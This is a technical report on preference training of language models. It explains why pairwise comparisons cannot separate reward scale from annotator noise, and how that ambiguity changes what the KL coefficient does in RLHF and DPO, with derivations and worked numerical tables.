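# Reward scale, annotator noise and the KL coefficient in preference training of language models

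## What are reward scale, annotator noise and the KL coefficient?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person, or an AI model standing in for one, reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers fit a scoring function to many thousands of these choices, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Annotator noise is the randomness in the choices. Reward scale is the factor that multiplies all the differences between scores. The KL coefficient sets the penalty, in units of score, for departing from the model's earlier behaviour. How these quantities relate depends on how the procedure turns choices into numbers.

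### Comparisons, a reward model and a policy

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can specify it. This is the main reason for asking annotators to compare responses. Comparing also means annotators don't have to invent a numerical scale, so nobody states how much better one response is than another.

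*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) presents an early version of the procedure for language models. As *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes it, the procedure starts with a model that has already learned from example answers. This model writes two responses to each prompt x, and an annotator marks the better one. Developers then fit a reward model to the marks. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the learned reward r(x, y) for response y to prompt x.

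In the second stage, developers train the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for the language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses. The policy begins as a copy of the starting model. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable.

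Without some restraint, this second stage tends to go wrong because the reward model learned from responses like those the starting model writes, and its scores are less reliable elsewhere. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) reports that over-optimised policies produce repeated text, sudden switches of language, strings of special characters, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a badly wrong answer. The usual remedy is a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations in 2026 use such a penalty and measure the distance as KL divergence.

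### From utility to a probability of choice

Suppose responses A and B have latent (unobserved) utilities u(A) and u(B), meaning how good each is by the annotator's own standard. Reading the responses adds an error to each utility, so the annotator compares u(A) + e(A) with u(B) + e(B) and picks the response with the larger sum. The annotator therefore picks A whenever e(B) − e(A) is smaller than the utility gap d = u(A) − u(B).

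Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) treat reward modelling this way in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They take each annotator's choice to be deterministic and attribute the randomness to differences in bias between annotators. The error term can therefore include lasting differences in taste as well as lapses of attention. Halpern and colleagues object to treating the two alike. They argue that when annotators really disagree, fitting one score to everyone's choices is a way of aggregating votes, even if it is described in statistical terms.

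To get a probability out of this, one has to assume a distribution for the errors. The Bradley-Terry model follows from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for maxima such as the highest river level in a year. Let e(A) and e(B) be independent Gumbel errors with the same scale T, so that the chance of an error below some value e is exp(−exp(−e/T)). Hold e(A) fixed for a moment. The annotator picks A if e(B) falls below e(A) + d, and the probability of that is

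exp(−w · exp(−d/T)), where w = exp(−e(A)/T).

Now let e(A) vary. Because e(A) is a Gumbel error, w has the density exp(−w) on the positive numbers, and averaging over e(A) means integrating exp(−w · exp(−d/T)) · exp(−w) from zero to infinity. The integral equals 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)). With sigmoid(z) as shorthand for 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), the result is

P(annotator picks A over B) = sigmoid((u(A) − u(B)) / T).

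The difference between the two Gumbel errors, e(B) − e(A), follows a logistic distribution with scale T and a standard deviation of about 1.8T. T is the noise temperature, and it has the same unit as utility. If one response is one unit of utility better than the other, annotators pick it 88% of the time when T is 0.5, 73% when T is 1 and 62% when T is 2, and the rate approaches 50% as T grows.

Gumbel errors are a modelling choice. Gaussian errors give a similar S-shaped curve, the Thurstone model, with a noise scale in the same position. Sun and colleagues say the logistic version is preferred because it fits data better and is mathematically convenient. They also point out that giving every pair its own independent logistic error would make comparisons among three responses inconsistent, since the sum of two independent logistic variables is not logistic. Giving each response its own Gumbel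 error avoids the problem.

Standard practice then sets T to 1. Rafailov and colleagues write the Bradley-Terry formula without a temperature. Sun and colleagues assume the standard logistic distribution, whose scale is 1, in their main derivation. In a remark on the general case, they keep the scale and add that the utilities can absorb it. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, carries the noise scale through the formulas and describes unit noise as the conventional formulation. The convention is harmless for predicting which response an annotator will pick, but it affects what the fitted score measures. Ideally, the learned reward r equals u/T plus a constant for each prompt, so a difference in r is a difference in quality divided by the noise in the judging.

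### The reward-model loss and log-odds

Write y_w for the response the annotator picked and y_l for the other. The training loss for one comparison is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

and developers minimise its average over the dataset. Some code bases use the form log(1 + exp(r(x, y_l) − r(x, y_w))), which Lambert shows to be the same thing.

Reward differences are easiest to read as log-odds. The odds of a choice are its probability divided by the probability of the opposite choice, and the log-odds is the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 50% has log-odds 0. At 73%, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 and the log-odds is about 1, while at 88% the odds are about 7.4 to 1 and the log-odds is about 2. Taking log-odds undoes the sigmoid, so with T set to 1, the log-odds of picking A over B is r(A) − r(B).

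| Reward gap (log-odds) | Predicted share picking the higher-scored response | Loss if the annotator picks it | Loss if the annotator picks the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |

The last two columns show why the gap doesn't grow without limit. If 73 of 100 annotators pick A, the average loss at a gap g is −0.73 · log sigmoid(g) − 0.27 · log sigmoid(−g). Its slope, sigmoid(g) − 0.73, is zero at a gap of about 1. Beyond that point, the 27 dissenting choices add more loss than the other 73 remove. The fitted gap therefore equals the log-odds of the observed choices.

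Sun and colleagues note that in real datasets for training reward models, a response typically appears in only one comparison, whereas Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks language models by users' votes, had more than 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models. A reward model therefore has to infer the split from similar responses to similar prompts, and how well it does this is a separate matter from the unit of its scores.

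The loss also doesn't determine the zero point of the rewards, since adding the same constant to both scores leaves the loss unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues mention the usual fix, which is to shift the rewards so that they average zero. This shift doesn't change the differences between scores.

### KL divergence and the training objective

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a policy π and a reference policy π_ref, on a prompt x, it is

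KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the sum over all responses y of π(y | x) · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference policy gives each 50%, a policy that gives A 80% and B 20% has a divergence of 0.8 · log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.5), or 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193 nats. A policy that always answers A has a divergence of 0.693 nats, the maximum in this example. The divergence increases much more when a policy favors responses that the reference policy hardly ever produces. If the reference gives B only 1%, a policy that splits its answers evenly has a divergence of 1.61 nats.

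A real language model has too many possible responses to sum over, so trainers estimate the KL divergence by sampling responses from the policy and averaging the difference in log-probability between the policy and the reference model.

The objective of the second stage puts the learned reward and the divergence together:

maximise the average over prompts of [ expected r(x, y) − lambda · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ], with y drawn from the policy.

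Lambda, the KL coefficient, is the amount of learned reward that offsets one nat of divergence. In the two-response example, let A have reward 1 and B reward 0. Moving from an even split to 80/20 in favor of A raises the expected reward by 0.3 and adds a KL penalty of 0.193 times lambda. At lambda = 1, the gain exceeds the penalty, so the move improves the objective. At lambda = 2, the penalty is 0.39, so staying at the even split or moving less gives a better result.

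Notation for the KL coefficient varies between papers. Rafailov and colleagues call it beta, while Halpern and colleagues use beta for its reciprocal, so that a larger value means a weaker penalty. Papers also differ in how they set the coefficient. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes both a constant coefficient and one that changes during training to reach a chosen KL divergence. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a constant coefficient of 0.001 and a divergence that typically stayed below 100 nats, so the total penalty was typically less than 0.1 units of reward. On the log-odds scale, a gap of 0.1 between two responses means that annotators would choose the higher-scoring one 52.5% of the time. The paper notes that such a small penalty might be unnecessary. It also says there is "no good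 reason" to use the preference model's score directly as the reward, except that earlier work had done so.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Its central quantity is the policy margin Delta, which is the log-probability of the picked response minus that of the other response under the policy, minus the same difference under the reference policy.

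Delta = [log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x)] − [log π_ref(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x)]

loss = −log sigmoid(beta · Delta)

This is the reward-model loss with beta · Delta in place of the reward gap. Beta takes the place of lambda, and the noise temperature is again missing from the formula. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference, so Delta is 0 and the loss is 0.69, as in the first row of the table. With beta at 0.1, a Delta of 10 corresponds to a reward gap of 1. Kruzhilov gives 0.01 to 0.2 as the standard range for beta. The method takes less compute and is simpler to run than the two-stage procedure, and Lambert names Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models trained with it or a variant.

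### The missing unit

Suppose two teams collect comparisons of the same responses from annotators who share the same utilities. The first team's annotators work carefully, with T = 1, and the second team's are hurried, with T = 2. If two responses differ by one unit of utility, their reward gap is 1 in the first team's reward model and 0.5 in the second's. Both teams set lambda to 1, so moving the policy from an even split to 80/20 incurs a penalty of 0.19 for each. The move gains 0.3 of reward for the first team, which exceeds the penalty, but only 0.15 for the second, which does not, even though the difference in utility is the same.

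Developers set lambda and beta relative to a reward whose unit the comparisons do not fix. What does a given value of lambda or beta mean, and does that meaning change with the annotators, the dataset or the reward model?

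## Why can comparisons not separate reward scale from annotator noise?

In the two-team example, the second team cannot tell from its own comparisons that its annotators were hurried. Careful annotators who saw half as much difference in quality would have made the same choices at the same rates, so collecting more comparisons doesn't help.

### The proof

Multiply every latent utility by some number c above zero, and multiply the noise temperature by c as well. The Bradley-Terry probability becomes

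sigmoid((c·u(A) − c·u(B)) / (c·T)) = sigmoid((u(A) − u(B)) / T).

When u and T are both multiplied by c, the c cancels for every pair of responses, so the probability of each choice stays the same. The probability of the whole dataset is the product of these probabilities, so it stays the same too. A developer can make T a trainable parameter, but the loss is equally low for every (cu, cT), so the fitted value of T depends on where the optimiser started or on whatever extra assumption the developer built in.

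It remains to show that nothing else is free. Suppose (u, T) and (u′, T′) give the same probability for every pair of responses to a prompt. The sigmoid always increases, so two different inputs never share an output, and therefore

(u(A) − u(B)) / T = (u′(A) − u′(B)) / T′.

If we hold B fixed and vary A over all the other responses, u′(A) equals (T′/T) · u(A) plus a constant. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states this as a separate proposition. So unlimited comparisons determine u/T only up to a constant for each prompt. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. Differences in u/T between responses to the same prompt are identifiable, but u and T themselves are not.

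We can also show this from single choices, without a formula for the probability. The annotator picks A when u(A) + e(A) is larger than u(B) + e(B). Multiplying all four numbers by c doesn't change which sum is larger. Every choice therefore stays the same, and so does anything a developer might calculate from the choices, such as agreement rates or one annotator's consistency over time.

### A pair at 90% and at 75%

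Suppose annotators with T = 1 pick the better of two responses 90% of the time. The odds are 9 to 1 and the log-odds is 2.20, so the responses are 2.20 units of utility apart. If T doubles, the log-odds halves to 1.10, which means odds of 3 to 1, and the annotators pick the better response 75% of the time. Halving the utility gap while keeping T = 1 also gives a log-odds of 1.10 and a rate of 75%.

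The figures come from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which also notes that doubling the temperature T is equivalent to halving every difference in return (the total reward of a sequence of actions). Its experiment used simulated annotators in a small grid world. The researchers had written the true reward function themselves, so they could set T by hand. Their method worked at T = 1.1 but did worse at T = 2. Someone who had only the labels from the T = 2 run could equally describe them as T = 1 labels for the same reward function with every reward halved.

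Adding a third response doesn't separate reward scale from annotator noise either. In the table, careful annotators see small differences among A, B and C, while hurried annotators see differences twice as large.

| Comparison | Utility gap if T = 1 | Utility gap if T = 2 | Log-odds | Share picking the better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| B over C | 2 | 4 | 2 | 88% |
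| A over C | 3 | 6 | 3 | 95% |

The third comparison checks the Bradley-Terry model, because the log-odds for A over C must equal the sum of the other two. If annotators picked A over C only 80% of the time, the model would be wrong for them. But both sets of gaps pass this check, so passing it is no evidence about T. The data do show that the gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B, whichever column is right.

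### Why more data does not help

More labels on one pair give a better estimate of the share of annotators who pick each response. If the true share is 75%, then 100 independent labels leave a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and 10,000 labels leave about 0.4. With 10,000 labels, a developer knows the log-odds, 1.10, to within roughly 2%. The utility gap is then 1.10 times T, to within the same 2%, but T can still be any positive number.

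The rate at which annotators agree with each other does not determine T. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that researchers agreed with each other about 73% of the time in one project on summaries, and that hired labelers agreed about 72.6% of the time in a later project on following instructions. If all the pairs were equally hard and the annotators chose independently, which is unrealistic, 73% agreement would mean that each annotator picked the better response 84% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. That is a log-odds of about 1.7, so the typical gap would be about 1.7 times T. Excellent annotators judging close pairs could produce the same figure as sloppy annotators judging easy ones.

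Asking the same annotator to repeat a comparison can show how much of the randomness comes from lasting taste and how much from lapses that won't recur. But multiplying both kinds of error and all the utilities by c leaves the ratio of the two errors unchanged, so repeated answers don't determine the reward scale. Adding new annotators doesn't determine it either, and if they are more or less careful than the old ones, their temperatures are additional unknowns.

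More varied pairs can help show which qualities a user cares about, but no choice of pairs can reveal T, because T divides every reward gap by the same amount. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much a user cares about each of several scored qualities, such as a story's coherence or length, from the user's choices between outputs. If coherence and length rise and fall together in every pair, the choices can't show which of them the user cares about, however many such pairs there are. A few pairs in which one rises without the other would show which one matters to the user.

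### Theorems that seem to say the opposite

Published proofs show that noisy comparisons determine rewards almost completely, including their scale. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) examines what unlimited data of various kinds would determine about a reward function. One kind is comparisons between trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions (for a language model, complete responses). The annotator in the paper's model chooses by the Bradley-Terry rule, with the return in place of u and an inverse temperature in place of 1/T.

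Comparisons between all possible fragments of trajectories provably determine the reward function exactly, except for rewards on transitions that can never happen. If annotators compare only whole trajectories from the start, more reward functions fit the comparisons, but the returns they give differ only by a constant that is the same for every trajectory. In both cases, the comparisons determine the scale of the reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) restates the result for whole trajectories and explains why it holds. The sigmoid gives a different output for every input, so each choice probability determines the difference between two returns, and all the differences together determine the returns up to an additive constant.

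Undoing the sigmoid turns a preference probability into log-odds, which equal the difference in return divided by the temperature T, so recovering the difference itself requires knowing T. Both works take the inverse temperature as given. Skalse and colleagues define the comparison data for a given environment and inverse temperature, and their theorems hold for those. If T is unknown, the data no longer rule out multiplying the reward by c. The theorems are correct, but they apply only when the annotators' noise level is already known.

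Skalse and colleagues also find that comparisons from annotators who never make mistakes do not determine the scale of the reward, even when everything else about the annotators is known. A perfect annotator always picks the better response, whether it is slightly better or far better, so the choices give only an order. Noisy annotators make more mistakes when two responses are close, so their comparisons are more informative, because the error rate also indicates the size of the gap. However, comparisons alone give that size only relative to the amount of noise, which they cannot determine. Skalse and colleagues warn that their results for noisy comparisons "rely very heavily on the precise structure of the decision noise" and on unlimited data.

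### Gaussian noise, and noise of unknown shape

None of this is peculiar to Gumbel errors. If the errors on A and B are independent and Gaussian, with standard deviations s(A) and s(B), the probability of picking A is

Φ((u(A) − u(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *A simple model of choice* (2019), a tutorial on an economics blog, works through a case with utilities of 3 and 1 and standard deviations of 1. The gap of 2 divided by √2 is 1.41, and the person picks the better option 92% of the time. With utilities of 30 and 10 and standard deviations of 10, the gap of 20 divided by √200 is also 1.41, and the rate is also 92%.

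*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) avoids assuming a particular curve. It sets the probability of picking A to F(u(A) − u(B)), where F is an unknown curve that rises from 0 to 1. This might seem to leave far more than the scale undetermined, since one could apparently stretch large gaps in u more than small ones and bend F to compensate.

With enough overlapping comparisons, that trick fails. Suppose annotators pick A over B exactly as often as they pick B over C. Whatever the shape of F, the two gaps are equal, so the gap between A and C is twice either of them. Any permitted distortion m of the gaps has to respect sums like this one:

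m(s + t) = m(s) + m(t).

This is Cauchy's functional equation, and its only increasing solutions are multiplications by a positive constant. Kallus uses it to show that sufficiently rich comparisons among three or more responses per prompt determine the utilities up to one positive scale factor and a constant for each prompt. The same ambiguity remains in the Bradley-Terry case when T is unknown, so assuming a logistic shape does not help find the scale.

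The assumption matters more in practice than the theorem might suggest. The proof needs data in which all three pairs from a suitable trio of responses can appear. Sun and colleagues noted that a response in a real reward-modelling dataset typically appears in a single comparison. If annotators saw only isolated pairs and F were unknown, one could recover only the order of the gaps from smallest to largest. A reward model can still combine pairs into trios by treating similar responses alike, but the result then depends on how well the model generalises.

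### The same problem in economics and preference learning

Economists who study discrete choice, such as whether people commute by car, bus or train, faced this problem long before anyone trained a language model. They model the utility of each option as a weighted sum of recorded features, such as fare and travel time, plus an error for everything the survey left out. Weights of β with an error variance of 1 give the same choice probabilities as weights of βσ with an error variance of σ². SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, the manual for a program that fits such models, explains this equivalence and cites Kenneth Train's textbook on discrete choice.

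The standard remedy is to fix the variance at a chosen value. In the logit model, that value is π²/6 (about 1.6), the variance of a Gumbel error with T = 1. Reward modelling uses the same convention. Setting the variance to 1 instead would shrink every fitted weight by a factor of about 1.28 without changing any prediction.

This matters when comparing two fitted models. Suppose the weights on fare and travel time in one city are half those in another. Commuters in the first city may care half as much about both, or their choices may depend twice as strongly on things the survey didn't record. Market researchers who compare the raw weights of two groups of customers can therefore mistake a difference in noise for a difference in taste. The ratio of the time weight to the fare weight is safe to compare because the noise cancels out, and it gives the amount of money a commuter would pay to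 save a minute.

In preference learning, *Preselection Bandits* (Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2020) studies a system that offers a user a shortlist, from which the user picks one item. The user picks each item with probability proportional to its score, v to the power γ, where v is the item's utility and γ is the "degree of preciseness" of the user's selections. Taking logarithms gives the familiar model, with u = log v and T = 1/γ. Bengs and Hüllermeier state that the utilities and γ are "not separately identifiable", and that fixing γ makes the utilities identifiable.

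Their system still needs a value for γ. In one of their examples, the system has to shortlist three of five items with fixed utilities. At γ = 1, the best shortlist is the top two items plus the worst one, which serves as a decoy and makes the user more likely to pick a good item. At γ = 0.05, the user picks almost at random, and the best shortlist is the top three. The best shortlist therefore depends on γ, which can't be inferred from the user's choices, so the designer has to choose it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* draws on the same work when it says that estimating an annotator's precision requires a calibration reward function. This is a reward function that the developer already knows and asks the annotator to judge by, as in the experiments of *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022).

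### Fixed by data or fixed by convention

Some papers report a temperature fitted from comparisons alone. In Shen and colleagues' model, for example, the log-odds of a choice is a weighted sum of the differences between two outputs' scores, divided by a temperature. They point out that multiplying the weights and the temperature by the same constant c does not change the log-odds, and they remove this ambiguity by requiring the weights to sum to 1.

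Suppose a user's choices show that the weight on coherence divided by T is 3, and the weight on length divided by T is 1. If the weights must sum to 1, they are 0.75 and 0.25, and T is 0.25. If they must sum to 100, they are 75 and 25, and T is 25. Both versions predict the same choices. The user's choices determine the 3-to-1 ratio between the weights, but the value of T depends on the rule about their sum. Under either rule, a user who cares twice as much about everything is assigned the same weights and the same T as one who chooses with half the noise.

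This is fine for their purpose, because they use the weights to blend several specialised language models into one. A blend needs only proportions, so they average over T and discard it. In simulations, they also checked the uncertainty ranges for the weights divided by T, which is the identifiable quantity. The 90% ranges contained the true value 88.9% of the time with 10 comparisons and 89.2% with 25, so even a few comparisons can give an estimate of this ratio with reliable uncertainty ranges.

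Setting T to 1 is a convention of the same kind. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) lists it among the assumptions under which a more general probabilistic reward model reduces to Bradley-Terry. A developer who trains a reward model this way uses the annotators' noise as the unit of reward without measuring it, so a reward of 1 would mean a different amount with other annotators. The choice of unit doesn't affect how responses are ranked or which of several is picked as the best, but it does affect the result of subtracting lambda times a KL divergence from the score.

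## What does the KL coefficient control when the reward has no fixed unit?

For a fixed reward model, a larger KL coefficient lambda keeps the trained policy closer to the reference policy. How close also depends on the unit of the reward, as an exact formula for the best policy shows.

### The optimal policy

Take a single prompt and suppose that training could give any probability to any response. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for maximising something under a constraint. Here the constraint is that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative for each response to zero gives

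r(y) − lambda · (log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1) = k,

where k is the same number for every response. The left side is what the objective gains from a little more probability on y. If it were larger for A than for B, moving some probability from B to A would improve the policy, so at the optimum it has to be equal for all of them. Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / lambda) / Z(x).

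Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses. Rafailov and colleagues note that it is expensive to estimate, so developers train a network towards π* instead of calculating it. For two responses Z(x) cancels, and the formula becomes easier to use:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] · exp((r(A) − r(B)) / lambda).

Training multiplies the reference policy's odds between two responses by a factor that depends on their reward gap and on the KL coefficient, lambda, so adding a constant to every reward for the prompt has no effect. When lambda is very large, the factor is close to 1 and the policy stays at the reference. As lambda approaches zero, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even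 with a perfect reward.

### Noise in the exponent

The reward enters the formula only as r/lambda, so if we multiply every reward and lambda by 10, the optimal policy stays the same. This holds even if the network can't represent π*, because the whole objective, expected reward minus lambda times the KL divergence, is multiplied by 10 for every policy, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

A change of annotators, however, rescales the rewards and leaves lambda where it was. Putting r = u/T into the formula gives

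π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(u(x, y) / (lambda · T)),

where ∝ means "proportional to". The policy's response to real differences in quality depends on lambda times T, the effective KL coefficient. Annotators who are twice as noisy have the same effect on the optimal policy as a doubled lambda. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, call the KL coefficient a temperature, which fits well here: the annotators have one temperature, the training objective has another, and the two multiply.

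Kruzhilov applies the KL coefficient to latent utility instead of the learned reward, so lambda in Kruzhilov's formulas equals lambda times T in this report's notation.

### Two equally likely responses

Suppose the reference policy gives A and B 50% each, and A is better by 2 units of utility. With lambda = 1 and T = 1, the reward gap is 2 and the trained policy's odds of answering A rather than B are e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1. It answers A 88% of the time. With T = 2 and the same lambda, the reward gap is 1, the odds are about 2.7 to 1, and the policy answers A 73% of the time.

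| Noise temperature T | lambda | lambda times T | Share of A | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 73% | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 88% | 0.33 | 0.76 |

The ranking is the same with the noisier annotators, but the policy gains about 40% less utility because the developer left lambda at 1. Halving lambda restores the original policy exactly. However, the developer can't learn from comparisons alone that T has doubled.

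### Normally distributed utility

With only two responses, the policy can't get any better than always answering A. A prompt with a great many possible responses leaves more room. Suppose the utilities of the reference policy's responses follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. Multiplying the curve by exp(u / (lambda · T)) and completing the square gives another bell curve of the same width, with its centre moved up. The shift is the mean gain in utility:

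gain = s² / (lambda · T).

The KL divergence between two bell curves of equal width is the squared shift divided by 2s², so

KL = s² / (2 · lambda² · T²).

Doubling the noise therefore halves the gain and quarters the KL divergence. With s = 1 and lambda = 0.2, raising T from 1 to 2 cuts the gain from 5 to 2.5 and the KL divergence from 12.5 to 3.1 nats.

Eliminating lambda times T from the two formulas leaves gain = s · √(2 · KL), in which the noise doesn't appear. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove that in a simplified model with Gaussian utilities and Bradley-Terry annotators, no policy can gain more than this for a given KL divergence. So if the reward model has learned u/T correctly, noise moves the policy along the best possible trade-off between utility and KL without making the trade-off worse.

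Limited data imposes a second ceiling. In the same model, M comparisons can't support a gain above s · √(2 · log(1 + 2pM)), where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Even if p were 1, the ceiling for 300,000 comparisons would be equivalent to 13.3 nats of divergence. A lambda low enough to take the policy beyond that would add divergence without adding utility.

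### Where real rewards leave the bell curve

If rewards are normally distributed, a gain of 5 standard deviations means that the reference policy would match or beat the new policy's average reward about once in 3.5 million attempts. At T = 2, it would do so about once in 160. When lambda times T is small, the formula therefore depends on the far upper tail of the reward distribution, where there is very little data.

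Aouad and colleagues scored 8,192 responses to each of four prompts with a large reward model. All four distributions were left-skewed, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22 (a bell curve has 0). A left-skewed distribution usually has a shorter upper tail than a bell curve, so the policy would run out of better responses sooner than the formula predicts. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) examined 5,000 scores for each of two partly written solutions to a competition mathematics problem. The main part of the distribution could be irregular or skewed, but the upper tail closely followed a bell curve. If that is typical, the formula might still work at moderate values of lambda times T when given the tail's own mean and standard deviation. But 5,000 samples from a bell curve reach only about 3.5 standard deviations above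 the mean, so these scores don't show what happens at 5 standard deviations.

If the reward has a heavy tail, meaning that very high rewards become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve, Z(x) is infinite and no value of lambda gives an optimal policy. To see why, suppose one response in a trillion gets a reward of a million. Raising its probability to one in a thousand adds 1,000 to the expected reward and only about 0.02 nats to the KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that under a heavy-tailed reward, some policies combine an arbitrarily high expected reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

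Existing reward models don't seem to have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores the reward model Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 responses from a chat model were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have added 13.35 nats of divergence but less than 0.03 of reward. They caution that future reward models may have heavier tails.

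The more immediate worry is what sits in the upper tail. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) examined 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more, so incorrect answers may dominate at the very top. The formula for π* shows what this could do. Say that correct answers score 1 higher on average, and that both groups follow bell curves, with variance 1 for the correct answers and 1.5 for the incorrect ones. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by

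exp(1/lambda − 0.25/lambda²).

The factor is 2.1 at lambda = 1 and peaks at 2.7 at lambda = 0.5. It is back to 1 at 0.25 and falls to 0.29 at 0.2, where training would make the model less accurate than the reference. If all the scores were half as large, the peak and the return to 1 would come at half these values of lambda. A coefficient large enough to avoid this loss of accuracy with one reward model may therefore be too small for another with larger scores.

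### What a coefficient of 0.1 does

Since the reward gap is the log-odds of the annotators' choice, the factor exp(gap / lambda) equals the annotators' odds raised to the power 1/lambda. Training multiplies the reference policy's odds by the annotators' odds when lambda = 1, and by the tenth power of the annotators' odds when lambda = 0.1.

| Share of annotators picking A over B | Factor at lambda = 1 | Factor at lambda = 0.5 | Factor at lambda = 0.1 |
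|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 2.3 | 58 |
| 73% | 2.7 | 7.4 | 22,000 |
| 88% | 7.4 | 55 | 490 million |

At lambda = 0.1, a modest 73% majority for A is enough to make A 22 times as likely as B, even if the reference policy produced B a thousand times as often as A. If the annotators were twice as noisy, the majority for the same pair would be 62%. Training would then multiply the odds of A over B by e⁵, or about 150, and B would remain more likely.

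Halpern and colleagues warn that weak regularisation can magnify errors that look minor when developers fit the reward model. The table indicates how large this effect can be. If the reward model overstates a gap by 0.5, the factor is 1.6 times too large at lambda = 1 and about 150 times too large at lambda = 0.1.

These are properties of the optimum, and training may stop long before reaching it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference in practice compared with stopping early at a chosen KL divergence, and that PPO already limits how far the policy moves in each step. When lambda is very small, it may well matter less than the number of training steps.

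A network that can't represent π* may also learn a policy quite different from it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards of 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one. The ideal policy keeps the reference policy's variety among valid answers. But suppose the network can represent only two policies, a varied one that is right 95% of the time and one that always repeats the same valid answer. The varied policy is much closer to the reference, while the repetitive policy earns 0.05 more reward. If the objective is divided by lambda, the first advantage stays fixed and the second becomes 0.05/lambda, so the repetitive policy scores higher when lambda is small enough. The paper presents this mechanism as a qualitative prediction of mode collapse, in which a model gives nearly the same answer every time.

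### Is a coefficient of 1 special?

Korbak and colleagues propose reading the formula for π* as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/lambda) as the likelihood of some evidence, and π* as the posterior. On this reading, KL-regularised training updates a distribution rather than maximising reward. The KL term is there because it makes the objective equal, up to a constant and a factor of lambda, to minus the KL divergence between the policy and the posterior.

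In one of their examples, r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, so exp(r) is that probability. At lambda = 1, the optimal policy is exactly the reference policy conditioned on the text being inoffensive. At lambda = 0.5, the likelihood is squared, as if two independent judges had both passed the text, and lambda = 0.1 corresponds to ten such judges. So when the reward is a log-probability of this kind, lambda = 1 counts the evidence once, as Bayes' rule requires.

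Differences in a reward fitted to comparisons are log-odds, so the reward has a similar interpretation even though it isn't itself the log-probability that a response has some property. The reference policy could write a huge batch of responses to one prompt, and a single annotator could pick a favourite from the whole batch, with an independent Gumbel error on each response. The chance of picking a particular response would be proportional to exp(u/T), and therefore to exp(r). As the batch grows, the distribution of favourites approaches π* at lambda = 1.

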